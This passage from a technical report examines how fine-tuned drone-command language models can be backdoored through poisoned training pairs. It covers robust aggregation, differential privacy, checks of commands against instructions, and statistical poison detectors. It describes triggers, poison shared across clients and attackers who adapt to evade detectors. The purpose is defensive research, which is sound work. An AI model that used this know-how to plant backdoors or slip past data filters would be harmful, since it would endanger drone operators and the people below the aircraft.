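where wₖ is client k's adapter and αₖ its weight. Because the distances are not squared, an update a thousand times farther away pulls no harder. The server can find this point with a few secure averages. It sends out a guess, each client gives itself less weight the farther its own update lies from the guess, and the masked average becomes the next guess. This takes about three times the communication of plain averaging, or roughly 54 megabytes per drone per round for the Essex adapter. Ahmed and colleagues cite a similar system for road vehicles, RSAM, which uses a private approximate median, but they did not adopt the method.

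The median tolerates corrupted updates if they carry less than half of the total weight, but each client calculates its own weight and the server can't check it. The method therefore handles poisoned data and tampered updates only if the compromised client still follows the averaging procedure. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built solely from secure averages can withstand a client that also deviates from that procedure.

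Differences between drones also cause problems here. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) reports that earlier schemes combining privacy and robustness fail when the clients' data differ, and that the updates need extra processing before they are aggregated.

### The swapped labels were barely measured

The swapped-label attack is the most relevant of the three to data poisoning, but the Essex experiments provide the least evidence about it. Ahmed and colleagues report that all three rules lost some performance and that Krum and the trimmed mean kept the model functional. However, they compare the rules on this attack using BLEU, a score that barely changes when a label is swapped.

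One of their examples pairs an order to return to base on a critical battery with the command type "Navigation" instead of "Emergency". A model that learned this could still get every other character of the JSON right. If it mislabelled every emergency order, and each mistake lowered that command's BLEU score by 0.1, the average would fall by only 0.01, because emergencies make up about 10% of the dataset. That drop is smaller than the spread among federated models with no attacker, which finished with scores from about 0.847 to 0.870.

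It would be useful to compare how often the poisoned model and an unpoisoned model label emergency orders as navigation. The harm would also depend on the drone's software. If the software acts only on the action field, a command with the wrong type but the action "return to base" still brings the drone home. If it uses the type to decide which orders take priority, the drone might finish its survey first.

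Geometric rules may be a poor defence against this attack. A client that trains faithfully on swapped labels sends an update of normal size that mostly trains the model in ordinary skills, such as writing the JSON. In a fleet of specialised drones, honest updates may differ from one another more than the poisoned update differs from them. Reading the training pairs would reveal the swap, but they are on the compromised drone.

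### Why privacy noise did not stop the poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and M the training process. Then for any set of outcomes S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that one example, such as a poisoned pair, can hardly change the result, which should limit the harm it does. In the Essex system, each client limits the size of every example's gradient and adds random noise after each training step, but two sign-flip attackers still wrecked the plain average with the noise switched on.

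The most basic reason is that each client adds the noise itself, so a compromised client can skip that step or tamper with its update afterwards. Noise from the honest clients does not remove what the attacker sends. There was also very little of it, about 0.0000016 per number, compared with 5.0 in the random-noise attack. The small amount also explains why the privacy noise did not interfere with Krum.

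An honest client that unknowingly trains on poisoned pairs would apply the noise properly, but the guarantee is too weak to help. The main experiments used ε = 8, and e⁸ is about 3,000, so a single pair could raise the probability of some behaviour from 0.03% to nearly 100% without violating the bound. The strictest setting tested, ε = 1, lets one pair multiply a probability by up to 2.7. These factors multiply with each added pair, so the limit for 25 poisoned pairs is a factor of about 72 billion.

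The true guarantee may be even weaker, because Ahmed and colleagues set the amount of noise with a formula for plain gradient descent but trained with AdamW. AdamW rescales each step, so limiting the gradients doesn't limit the steps in the same way. More noise might reduce the effect of some poisoning, but it would also impair learning from clean data. An earlier version of their system, which added all the noise once per round, collapsed by the second round.

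### Poison spread thinly over honest clients

Krum and the trimmed mean both assume that most clients send clean updates. That assumption can fail even if no drone is compromised. If one supplier of synthetic data sold poisoned pairs to every operator in a fleet, every client would train honestly but send an update with the same backdoor. *FedDetox* (2026) calls a related problem "unintended data poisoning", in which clients don't know that their data contain harmful examples, whether or not someone planted them.

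Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested how poisoned data spread across honest clients affects text models. Ten clients trained LoRA adapters for Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on question-answering data over 100 rounds. Some questions contained a trigger, either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string of letters, and their answers ended with a malicious link. With 10% of the data poisoned and spread over all the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

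They also varied how many clients held poisoned data, with 10% of each affected client's data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate was under 1% with one in ten clients affected and over 60% with four in ten. Krum kept the rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients were affected, but failed when a majority were. When every client's data contain the backdoor, Krum can only choose a poisoned update, and taking the middle of the updates' values also gives a poisoned result.

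*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested four datasets and four kinds of trigger with 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in 12 of the 16 combinations with Krum, and in 13 with the trimmed mean. By contrast, *SafeLM* (2026) tested backdoors from a minority of malicious clients, and Krum cut the attack success rate from 91.3% to 23.4%. Krum can therefore be useful or nearly useless depending on how the poison is distributed across clients, which the server cannot directly observe.

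The poisoned examples were spread thinly as a share of each client's data, but they added up across clients. In three of the four *ProtegoFed* datasets, 5,000 training examples were divided among 25 clients, so each client had about 200 examples, of which about 20 were poisoned, and there were 500 poisoned examples in total. Each client went through its data 100 times. Twenty-five poisoned examples were enough for a backdoor in Lelle's much simpler classifier, and if a similar number worked here, each client would need only one. Neither federated study varied the amount of clean data, so they can't show whether the total number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters.

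The defence that worked in the *ProtegoFed* experiments checks training examples instead of model updates. Before training starts, each client sorts its own examples by the effect they would have on the model, and the server helps the clients agree on what clean data look like without seeing any of it. The clients found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples in the main tests, and the attack success rate fell to zero. The method depends on honest clients, so a fleet that might contain a compromised drone would also need robust aggregation. Nobody appears to have tried the combination on drone commands, and the Essex experiments did not include a backdoor or any poison shared between clients.

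## Checking command records for meaning and physical plausibility

The federated defence that found nearly all the poisoned examples inspected them on the machines that held them. Anyone who holds command pairs can also make a simpler check, by testing whether each command is correct for its instruction. This is possible because a drone instruction permits only a limited set of correct commands, whereas a request for a poem has countless good answers. "Climb to 100 metres", for example, has one right action and one right altitude.

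Let C(x, k) be the set of commands that correctly carry out instruction x in circumstances k, such as the drone's position, the local names of sites and the units the team uses. A pair (x, y) is true if y is in C(x, k). A reviewer can therefore test many records for truth as well as for oddness. Oddness is judged against the other records, so a bad pair looks less odd when there are many like it, and a correct but unusual order may look suspicious. Truth doesn't depend on the other records, so a pair that is false in a set of 1,000 is also false in a set of 120,330. This is useful because the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data.

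The main objection is that operators are often vague and nobody has written k down. Only someone who knows the team's habits can tell what "Take it round the back at the usual height" means. Even a clear order leaves some fields open. "Photograph the bridge" gives no altitude, so poisoned pairs that always chose a low one might never contradict the order. The objection is strong for open fields, but weaker for the robot attacks described earlier, which mostly made the machine turn the wrong way, stop or do a different task, all of which contradict the instruction. A team could also make many more fields checkable by writing down its conventions, such as site coordinates and default heights.

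### Five records and four checks

Suppose a reviewer has five invented records, of which the first four are wrong and the fifth is unclear:

1. "Climb to 90 metres and hold" has an altitude of 9,000.
2. "Motor two is overheating, put it down now" has the right action, a landing, but the command type "Navigation" instead of "Emergency".
3. "Inspect the pump station" has a latitude that is wrong by 0.01 degrees, or about 1.1 kilometres.
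4. "Turn left 90 degrees" has a valid command to turn right.
5. "Go a bit higher and check the other side" has a climb to 60 metres and a flight to the north wall of a building.

The reviewer can check the format, compare the instruction with the command, replay the command in a simulator and, if the drone really flew, look at the flight's logs:

| Record | Format and ranges | Instruction against command | Simulator | Telemetry and operator log |
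|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Impossible altitude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Emergency labelled as navigation | Only if the action belongs to a single type | Yes | No | No, unless the log records the type |
| 3. Wrong latitude | No | Only with a list of sites | Only if the test includes the site | Yes, if the drone went to the right place |
| 4. Wrong turn | No | Yes, if the judge knows the sign convention | Yes | Yes, if the drone turned the right way |
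| 5. Ambiguous order | No | Flags it as unclear | No | May settle what the operator meant |

### Format and ranges

A program can do this check with only the record, the permitted fields and the limits on their values, and it can go through the whole Essex dataset in seconds. The first record fails because 9,000 is far above the 400-metre limit. The other four pass because each contains a command that would be right in some situation. The automatic checks on the Essex pairs were of this kind.

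A program can also check fields against each other or against a map. In *UAVBench*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2025) built a set of 50,000 drone scenarios in JSON and checked them in stages for format, geometry, physical feasibility and safety. Such checks can reject a position below ground or outside the geofence. The scenarios also specify hovering power and an energy reserve, so a similar program could reject a flight that the battery can't support. None of these checks would catch a wrong latitude if the correct and incorrect positions were both inside the geofence.

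### Comparing the instruction with the command

The simplest way to compare an instruction with its paired command is to use a rule-based program that extracts numbers, units and directions from the instruction and looks for them in the command. It would flag "left" paired with a right turn, but it would miss "swing it to port" unless somebody had added "port" to the rules. The "pump station" instruction gives no coordinates, so the program would also need the list of sites to check that record.

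A language model handles varied wording better. *APIGen* (2024), which generated training data for models that call software functions, gave a second model the user's request, the function call and the result of running it, and asked whether they matched. In *LoopTool* (2025), a judge model compares the recorded call with the trained model's own call and decides which is wrong. But a model trained on poisoned pairs might produce a call that matches the poisoned record, so the comparison would show no conflict. The call used for comparison should come from a model that has not been trained on the suspect data.

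The closest available measurements to checks on drone commands come from work on database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of a question and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Their agent, based on OpenAI's o3, ran test queries on the database before it judged a pair. Human experts confirmed 83% of its flags on one benchmark and 89% on another. The agent also found 138 of 161 errors that a different team had reported. In one faulty pair, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude.

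More than half of the pairs in both benchmarks were wrong, so any flag had a good chance of being right. Poisoned command pairs would be much rarer. If the agent found 86% of the errors in the first benchmark, it must also have flagged about a fifth of the good pairs. At those rates, if 25 of the 12,033 Essex training pairs were poisoned, it would flag about 21 of the poisoned pairs and 2,400 of the others. At ten seconds each, one person could read all the flagged pairs in under seven hours, compared with about 33 hours for the whole training set. The agent would probably raise fewer false alarms on command pairs, because they are simpler than SQL queries.

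Having the model select records for people to review, as *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) proposes, therefore makes more sense than letting it delete them. That project examined translations of English sentences into formal logic and found annotation errors in about 42% of them. Automatic deletion can shrink a dataset considerably. In *DKL* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 70B rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped every pair that scored below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed, but it also cut one set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554.

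Measuring what a judge misses is harder. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, combined the answers of four language models and flagged labels that the combined answer contradicted. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the flagged labels were real errors. But the team assumed that any label the models agreed with was correct, so errors the models accepted didn't count as misses. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged items using a statistical method for analysing test answers and reported results for unflagged items too. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

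Judges cost little to run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the cost of running several judges on 5,003 grading decisions. Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, cost about 6 cents in total, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $20, or 325 times as much. At the same prices per decision, checking each of the 14,446 Essex pairs once would cost about 18 cents with Jev and $59 with Gemini.

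The judge also needs the local conventions. A positive turning rate means left in ROS 2 but right in PX4's coordinate frame, so a judge using the wrong convention would accept a turn in the wrong direction. For the ambiguous order, the best answer is "can't tell", and the judge's instructions should allow it. In the Essex format, the command for an ambiguous order should flag the missing information, and a reviewer can check for that flag without knowing what the operator meant.

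### Replay in a flight simulator

A replay needs the command, a model of the aircraft and its autopilot, and a map of the surroundings. It also needs a test of success based on the instruction, because a simulator calculates where the drone goes but not where the operator wanted it to go. The replay would settle the question about the turn, since the simulated drone would turn right. With the wrong latitude, the drone would fly smoothly to an empty field, so the test would have to check whether it had reached the pump station. The replay would not reveal the mislabelled emergency, because the drone lands either way.

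*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a simulator adds. The researchers had the language model o3-mini write programs for five types of drone mission, checked them and sent the faulty ones back for repair. Of 293 programs, 151 passed checks of their syntax, the drone functions they used and their agreement with the mission description, but only 48 of those also passed a check of the simulated flight. In a related test without the flight check, the delivery drone hit a building in 8 of 10 runs, and the farm survey started from the wrong edge in all 10.

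A simulator would probably add less for the Essex pairs, because a single turn or landing can go wrong in fewer ways than a complicated mission. All 103 programs that failed only at the later stage came from three complicated missions, and 64 of them were for inspecting radio towers, which involves searching an area at the right height and spacing.

For tasks with a known correct path, AeroEval compares each waypoint with the reference and allows an error of 2 metres. This check would easily catch a 1.1-kilometre error if the reference came from somewhere other than the suspect record. The five mission types have no single correct path, so o3-mini read the drone's positions as text and judged the flight. Of 15 flights labelled by experts, the model accepted all 3 good ones and 3 of the 12 bad ones. With so few flights, the true share of bad flights it accepts could be anywhere from about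 9% to 53%. Asking again would seldom have helped, because the model gave the same verdict three times on 14 of the 15 flights. Ordinary code that calculated the distance to each obstacle would probably do better.

Replay can also reveal bad numbers in a valid command. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), some simulated missions failed even though every command was valid and the drone had correctly detected its target. The values in the commands made the drone stop short of or fly past a target area with a radius of 0.5 metres. Feng and colleagues compared the results of generated commands in AirSim with those of standard handwritten commands. That comparison should expose a line like the one in their example, which would move the drone about 4 metres instead of 2.

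This check takes much longer than the first two. In AeroEval, successful runs took between about two minutes and 2.4 hours, including repairs and simulation. Replaying a single command would be faster. If each replay took 30 seconds, the 12,033 training pairs would need about 100 hours on one simulator, or just over six hours on 16. The result would also depend on how realistic the simulator was. Astu and colleagues flew three accepted missions on a small real drone, and all three succeeded, but they flew each only once.

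### Telemetry and operator logs

If a record comes from a real flight, a reviewer can compare the command with the telemetry, the aircraft's record of its position, speed and heading. The comparison takes little computation, but someone has to store the logs and match their timing to the commands. Datasets generated by a language model, such as the Essex one, have no telemetry to compare because no flights took place.

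If someone changed the latitude in the record after the drone flew to the pump station, the telemetry would differ from the record by 1.1 kilometres. But if the drone received the wrong latitude and flew there, the telemetry would match the bad command, and the reviewer would need the operator's log to see whether the operator cancelled the flight or sent a correction. The log can also help with the ambiguous order. If the drone was at 40 metres on the south side of the building and the operator didn't object to what it did next, then 60 metres and the north wall were probably right.

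Telemetry can't confirm very small differences in movement. Ramos Silva and Burke asked language models to move real drones one metre in a randomly chosen direction. The error in the autopilot's position estimate was also about a metre, so the flights showed that the drones had moved the right way but not exactly how far. An insider who can alter command records may also be able to alter the telemetry logs, unless the logs are signed.

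Recordings of robot arms allow a similar check. In Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, one still image repeats for all 15 seconds, and the target position for the joints is the same in every frame. It is physically implausible for an arm to stay still for 15 seconds while under an order, unless it is already in position, and a short program could look for such episodes. Bühler and Schutera did not test a detector. They recommend research on detecting anomalies in recorded movements and leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could find. Their episodes may be unusually easy to spot, because other attacks on robot arms used coherent recordings of a different task. Those movements are physically normal, so a reviewer would have to compare them with the instruction.

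### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

GPT-4o-mini wrote the Essex pairs. If the same model also checked them, it might miss its own errors. Astu and colleagues used o3-mini for both writing and checking, and acknowledge that the errors may be correlated.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Most of the agreement therefore did not depend on a shared developer or architecture, and agreement was higher among more accurate models. On a second leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with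 33% by chance.

Suppose a judge writes its own command for each instruction and accepts the pair if the two commands match. It then accepts a wrong pair only if it makes the same mistake as the writer:

P(accepts a wrong pair) = P(judge is wrong | writer is wrong) × P(same wrong command | both are wrong)

If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the writer, and there are three equally likely wrong commands, it accepts about 3% of the writer's mistakes. But if the same instructions confuse both models, the judge might be wrong on 50% of the instructions the writer gets wrong. If both models then choose the same wrong command 60% of the time, the agreement rate from the second leaderboard, the judge would accept 30% of the writer's mistakes.

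Rao and Callison-Burch found even stronger agreement when models graded text. They gave language models from other companies the items on which two classifiers had made their most confident errors. The language models repeated the error in 96.0% of verdicts for one classifier and 86.5% for the other, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. More expensive models repeated them too. Some of these "errors" may only reflect that the models and the human graders interpreted the scores differently, which would be less of a problem for a drone command such as "turn left".

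Mistakes shared by the generator and the judge matter most if someone has corrupted the generator, because a judge built on the same corrupted model could have the same backdoor and accept every pair that contains the trigger. They matter less if a person wrote the poisoned pairs, because the judge isn't especially likely to make that person's errors.

Rules and simulators fail for different reasons than language models do, so they complement a language model better than a second one would. In AeroEval, 44% of runs succeeded with only the program checks, 56% with only the flight check and 88% with both. The 88% figure is probably a little too high, because it counts missions that the checks themselves accepted, and the flight judge is known to accept some bad flights.

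### Ordinary errors and deliberate poison

The detection rates above are for ordinary errors. The tests on deliberately poisoned training records, which used text-only models, had much worse results. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones to make a model reveal other people's training questions. Most of the filters they tried, including a language-model judge, found almost none of the poison. The best filter, a statistical anomaly detector, had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A filter that found 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and also flagged 62 clean ones would score about the same.

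However, those poisoned examples were valid answers. Each attack pair matched a request for a question on some topic with a suitable question on that topic. The result is therefore a reason to worry about poison in fields that an instruction leaves open, but it is little evidence about an order to hover that is paired with a landing. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoned text can survive filtering, in tests that included a judge given a full description of the attack.

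Commands that contradict their instructions may be easier to detect. The second language model that stopped most of the attacks on the robot car did so by checking the robot's output as it ran, and a reviewer could use one in the same way to check a training file.

A drone team could test the checks on its own data by adding 100 mismatched pairs to a copy of the file and counting how many the checks find. The mismatches should include small errors in coordinates and altitude as well as wrong actions, because a judge that finds every swapped landing command may still miss a latitude that is wrong by 0.01 degrees.

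## Finding poisoned examples by their statistical traces

Statistical detectors look for training examples that resemble one another, or affect the model, in an unusual way. Unlike a reviewer's check of commands against instructions, this method doesn't depend on what either means. In principle, it can therefore find poison in fields that the instruction doesn't specify, such as the altitude for "photograph the bridge".

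These methods all look for a pattern that the poisoned examples share. A model learns to land whenever an order mentions a grey barn only if several training pairs link that phrase to a landing. The poisoned pairs must therefore share something the model can learn, and a detector might be able to find it too. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers have looked for this pattern in places such as the model's internal representations, neuron activity and training loss.

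### Legitimate commands share patterns too

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one of their image examples, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats without changing the correct labels, and the trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. In another, a tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although nobody tampered with the data.

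Command data contains many such patterns. "Pad two" might occur in 25 pairs and always lead to a landing, because the drones land there. Orders about an overheating motor might form a small, tight group unlike anything else in the file.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how confidently, on average, models give the recorded label to examples with a certain feature, after training on exactly k examples that contain it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

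s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one. This is less convincing for drones, because the strongest features in command data probably include words such as "land", which the operator wants the model to respond to. Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of computation. For one illustration, they trained 100,000 image models on random halves of a dataset.

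A drone team can settle such cases by reading the flagged pairs, since landing is the correct response to "put it down on pad two" but not to "hover by the grey barn". Statistical detectors, like language-model judges, are therefore more useful for selecting pairs for a person to read than for determining which to delete.

### Phrases that predict an action

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) treats a backdoor as a spurious correlation, a link between input and output that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. The simplest way to look for one is to count how often each phrase appears with each action.

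Suppose that "grey barn" occurs in 25 command pairs and all 25 have the action "land". If the 34 actions in the Essex format were equally common, chance would predict 25/34, or about 0.74 landings. A standard measure of the difference is

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

where n is the number of pairs with the phrase, k the number of those with the action, and p the action's share of all pairs. Here z is about 29. The probability that 25 unrelated pairs would all have the same action is 34⁻²⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁷.

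Suppose "bring it home" also occurs in 25 pairs, all with the action "return to base". Its z is also 29. A stricter threshold can't separate the two phrases, because neither pattern is a coincidence. Many of the highest scores in a command dataset will belong to phrases that name the action, and deleting those pairs would remove the examples the model needs to learn what commands mean.

A person can sort the phrases quickly, though, because "bring it home" should predict an action and the name of a barn shouldn't. One decision covers all 25 pairs. The score also stays high when some clean examples contain the trigger. If 12 more pairs mention the barn and none of them is a landing, z is still about 23. The method fails when the trigger is something other than a fixed phrase, such as an unusual writing style. It also misses changes to altitudes or coordinates unless someone counts phrases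 against those fields too.

*SCOUT* (2025) replaces the counts with a temporary classifier trained on a balanced part of the data. It measures how strongly each token pushes the classifier towards a particular class and removes the suspicious examples. This makes a fine-tuning run take 19–32% longer. SCOUT is designed for outputs with a single class, but a drone command has several fields.

Another method compares word frequencies with those in a trusted dataset. In tests for *Phantom Transfer*, such a filter found every example that contained an obvious nonsense trigger, with no false positives. In datasets with subtler poison, it flagged only 4–5% of the examples, hardly more than the 3.6% it wrongly flagged in a clean dataset. The subtler poison had no trigger phrase and changed the model's opinion of a person, a religion or a country. This poison worked much better when the prompts were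 open-ended. An instruction to land leaves little freedom in the answer, so poison of this kind is probably less effective in command data, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Perplexity and training loss

For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, perplexity, the measure of unpredictability from the pretraining experiments, is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

ONION, a filter from 2021, leaves out each word in turn and deletes the word if perplexity drops sharply without it. This works when the trigger is out of place in the sentence, as a random string of letters would be, but it can miss an ordinary phrase such as "grey barn". If the perplexity comes from a general-purpose model, the filter might also delete genuine radio shorthand such as "RTB" for "return to base".

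ONION has performed poorly in recent tests on generative models. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, at a poison rate of 10%. With ONION, the attack still succeeded more than half of the time in 12 of the 16 combinations, and clean accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao and colleagues) reports that ONION usually found no poisoned examples in its experiments and sometimes destroyed whole sentences.

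Other filters remove the examples with the highest training loss, which are those whose recorded answers the model predicts least well. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 examples, 1% of which were poisoned to teach Llama-7B unwanted refusals. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as removing half at random would. The paper suggests that the model had already learned to refuse some requests in earlier training, so the poisoned refusals didn't produce unusually high loss.

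A landing command is also routine output for a drone model, and is surprising only when paired with an instruction to do something else. A separate model trained on trusted pairs of instructions and commands could detect the conflict. But if it were only as accurate as the clean Essex model, its action would differ from the recorded one in about 12% of unpoisoned pairs, causing roughly 1,400 false alarms in the training set.

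### Internal representations

As a model processes an example, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the example's internal representation. Examples that the model treats alike tend to have similar representations. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images. For each label, their method subtracts the average representation R̂ from every example's representation R(xᵢ). It then finds v, the direction in which the examples vary most, and gives each example a score:

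τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The method removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. In experiments, this brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean model's rate.

The method assumes that poison causes more variation than anything else among examples with the same label. In a simplified calculation, if a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the poisoned average lies a distance D from the clean one, the poison adds variance of ε(1 − ε)D² in that direction. With 25 poisoned pairs among 354 genuine landings, D has to be about four times the natural spread before the poison clearly dominates, compared with about 22 times if the defender analyses all 12,033 training pairs together. Using the action as the label therefore helps a lot, but only if the poison changes the action.

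The defender also has to decide how many examples to remove. The original procedure removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. If a drone team expected 25 poisoned pairs and applied this rule to all 34 actions, it would remove about 1,275 pairs, at least 1,250 of them clean. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models of program code.

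A detector can also sort the representations into clusters. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) does this for short spoken commands in 12 classes, the closest of these tasks to commanding a robot. It gives each cluster its most common label and discards recordings with any other label. A drone version could group instructions by meaning, so that a hover order paired with a landing would stand out among other hover orders, even if the poisoned pairs didn't form their own cluster. But 63% of the clean recordings in that dataset belong to a single class, so a clean recording from a rare class could easily end up in a cluster dominated by the common class and be discarded.

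CUBE, from 2022, fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and then clusters the model's representations of the examples. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, ran CUBE on the same four question-answering datasets with three kinds of trigger. It found every poisoned example but, judging by its F1 scores, also flagged between 10% and 66% of the clean ones. In the *ProtegoFed* experiments, CUBE usually found nothing, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples, a few hundred or fewer per client. A drone team with about 354 pairs per action could have the same problem if it clustered each action separately.

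Four representation-based filters, including spectral signatures, also failed against *Phantom Transfer*. After filtering, the attack succeeded 30–82% of the time, depending on the filter and the target, compared with 36–78% after deleting a random tenth of the data. The filters analysed representations from a separate text encoder, so the poisoned model's own representations might have worked better.

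### Gradients of single examples

A gradient describes how training on an example would change the parameters. For the model's output layer, the gradient of one example is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where pₜ holds the probabilities that the model gives to every possible token at position t, eₜ has a 1 for the recorded token and 0 for all others, and hₜ is the model's internal state. Two examples have similar gradients if they correct similar mistakes in similar contexts.

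Wu and colleagues used this to build a detector called GraCeFul. It calculates G for each example before any fine-tuning and converts it into frequencies, much as image compression does. It keeps the lowest sixty-fourth of the frequencies and compresses them to 32 numbers. It then splits the dataset into two clusters and deletes the smaller one, on the assumption that an attacker poisoned only a minority of the examples.

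With 10% of the data poisoned, GraCeFul found 87–100% of the poisoned examples in 12 tests, with practically no false positives, judging by its F1 scores. On one dataset it took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for training. But its last step always splits the data into two clusters and deletes one, even when there is no poison. *GradSentry* reports that on clean datasets, GraCeFul removed 21% of the data on average and almost half of one dataset.

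The detector in *GradSentry* gives each example its own score instead. It takes the 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆ of G, which measure how much of the gradient points in each of its main directions, and calculates how evenly they are spread:

H = −(1 / log 16) Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ, where qⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 count equally. Poisoned examples had higher H than clean ones, and the detector found all of them at every poison rate from 1% to 90%. At a 10% poison rate, its false positive rate was below 0.1% on two datasets, about 0.6% on a third, and 8 to 10% on the fourth. The detector takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so it could score the Essex training set in ten minutes or less.

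These are the best detection results for generative models covered here, but the poison may have been unusually easy to find. In every case, the attacker added the same invitation to click a link after a normal answer. G contains one term for each output token, so the extra text alone could make poisoned gradients look alike and spread them over more directions. A poisoned landing command has the same tokens as a genuine one and is wrong only for the instruction it is paired with. Nobody has published a test of either gradient detector on such pairs.

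### Influence estimates

An influence estimate predicts how the model's loss on a trusted example z would change if a training example zᵢ had slightly more weight:

I(zᵢ, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is now the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so practical methods use approximations.

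In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) applied this to nine models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the document's sentiment, changed a fact, or added toxic or biased wording. The detector keeps the most influential fifth of the examples, then compares each summary with its document. At a poison rate of 10%, that fifth contained 71–86% of the poisoned examples. The paper reports a higher recall (the share of all poisoned examples found) of 84–94% after the second check. But that check examines only the top fifth and can't find poison outside it, so the lower figures are probably a better guide.

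This method suits these attacks because they had no trigger. If an attacker plants a backdoor and none of the trusted examples contains the trigger, the poisoned pairs may have little influence on those examples. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence estimates on backdoors and found that they worked well for a single trigger but became much less accurate as the number of triggers grew. The simpler method of comparing the examples' representations remained more accurate.

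Attackers who know which trace a detector looks for can make poisoned examples harder to detect. Thota and Nilizadeh found that such an attacker reduced recall from 90.4% to 73.8%. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the same problem for detectors that rely on poisoned examples having distinctive representations. The *GradSentry* detector still found all the poisoned examples in a similar test, but its developers designed the attack, and an outside attacker might do better.

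### Most flags are false when poison is rare

These tests mostly used poison rates of 10%, while 25 poisoned pairs in the Essex training set would be 0.2%. The difference has a large effect on how many of a detector's flags are correct. Let π be the poison rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then

share of flags that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A detector with 90% recall would find about 22 of the 25 poisoned pairs. With a false positive rate of 2%, it would also flag about 240 of the 12,008 clean pairs, so under 9% of its flags would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag only about 12 clean pairs, and about 65% of its flags would be correct. With 100% recall, it would find two or three more poisoned pairs, but these percentages would barely change.

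High precision in a published test can therefore be misleading. In the standard test by Thota and Nilizadeh, 89% of the flags were correct. At a poison rate of 10%, that corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1.2%. With the same recall and false positive rate on the Essex pairs, only about 13% of the flags would be correct.

The *GradSentry* tests on completely clean data are a closer guide to what would happen with so little poison. The table applies their average false positive rates to the Essex pairs and generously assumes that each detector finds all 25 poisoned ones:

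| Detector | False positive rate, average | Range over four datasets | Clean Essex pairs flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 26.6% | 9–43% | about 3,200 | 0.8% |
| GraCeFul | 20.6% | 4–48% | about 2,480 | 1% |
| GradSentry | 2.8% | 0.1–11% | about 340 | 7% |

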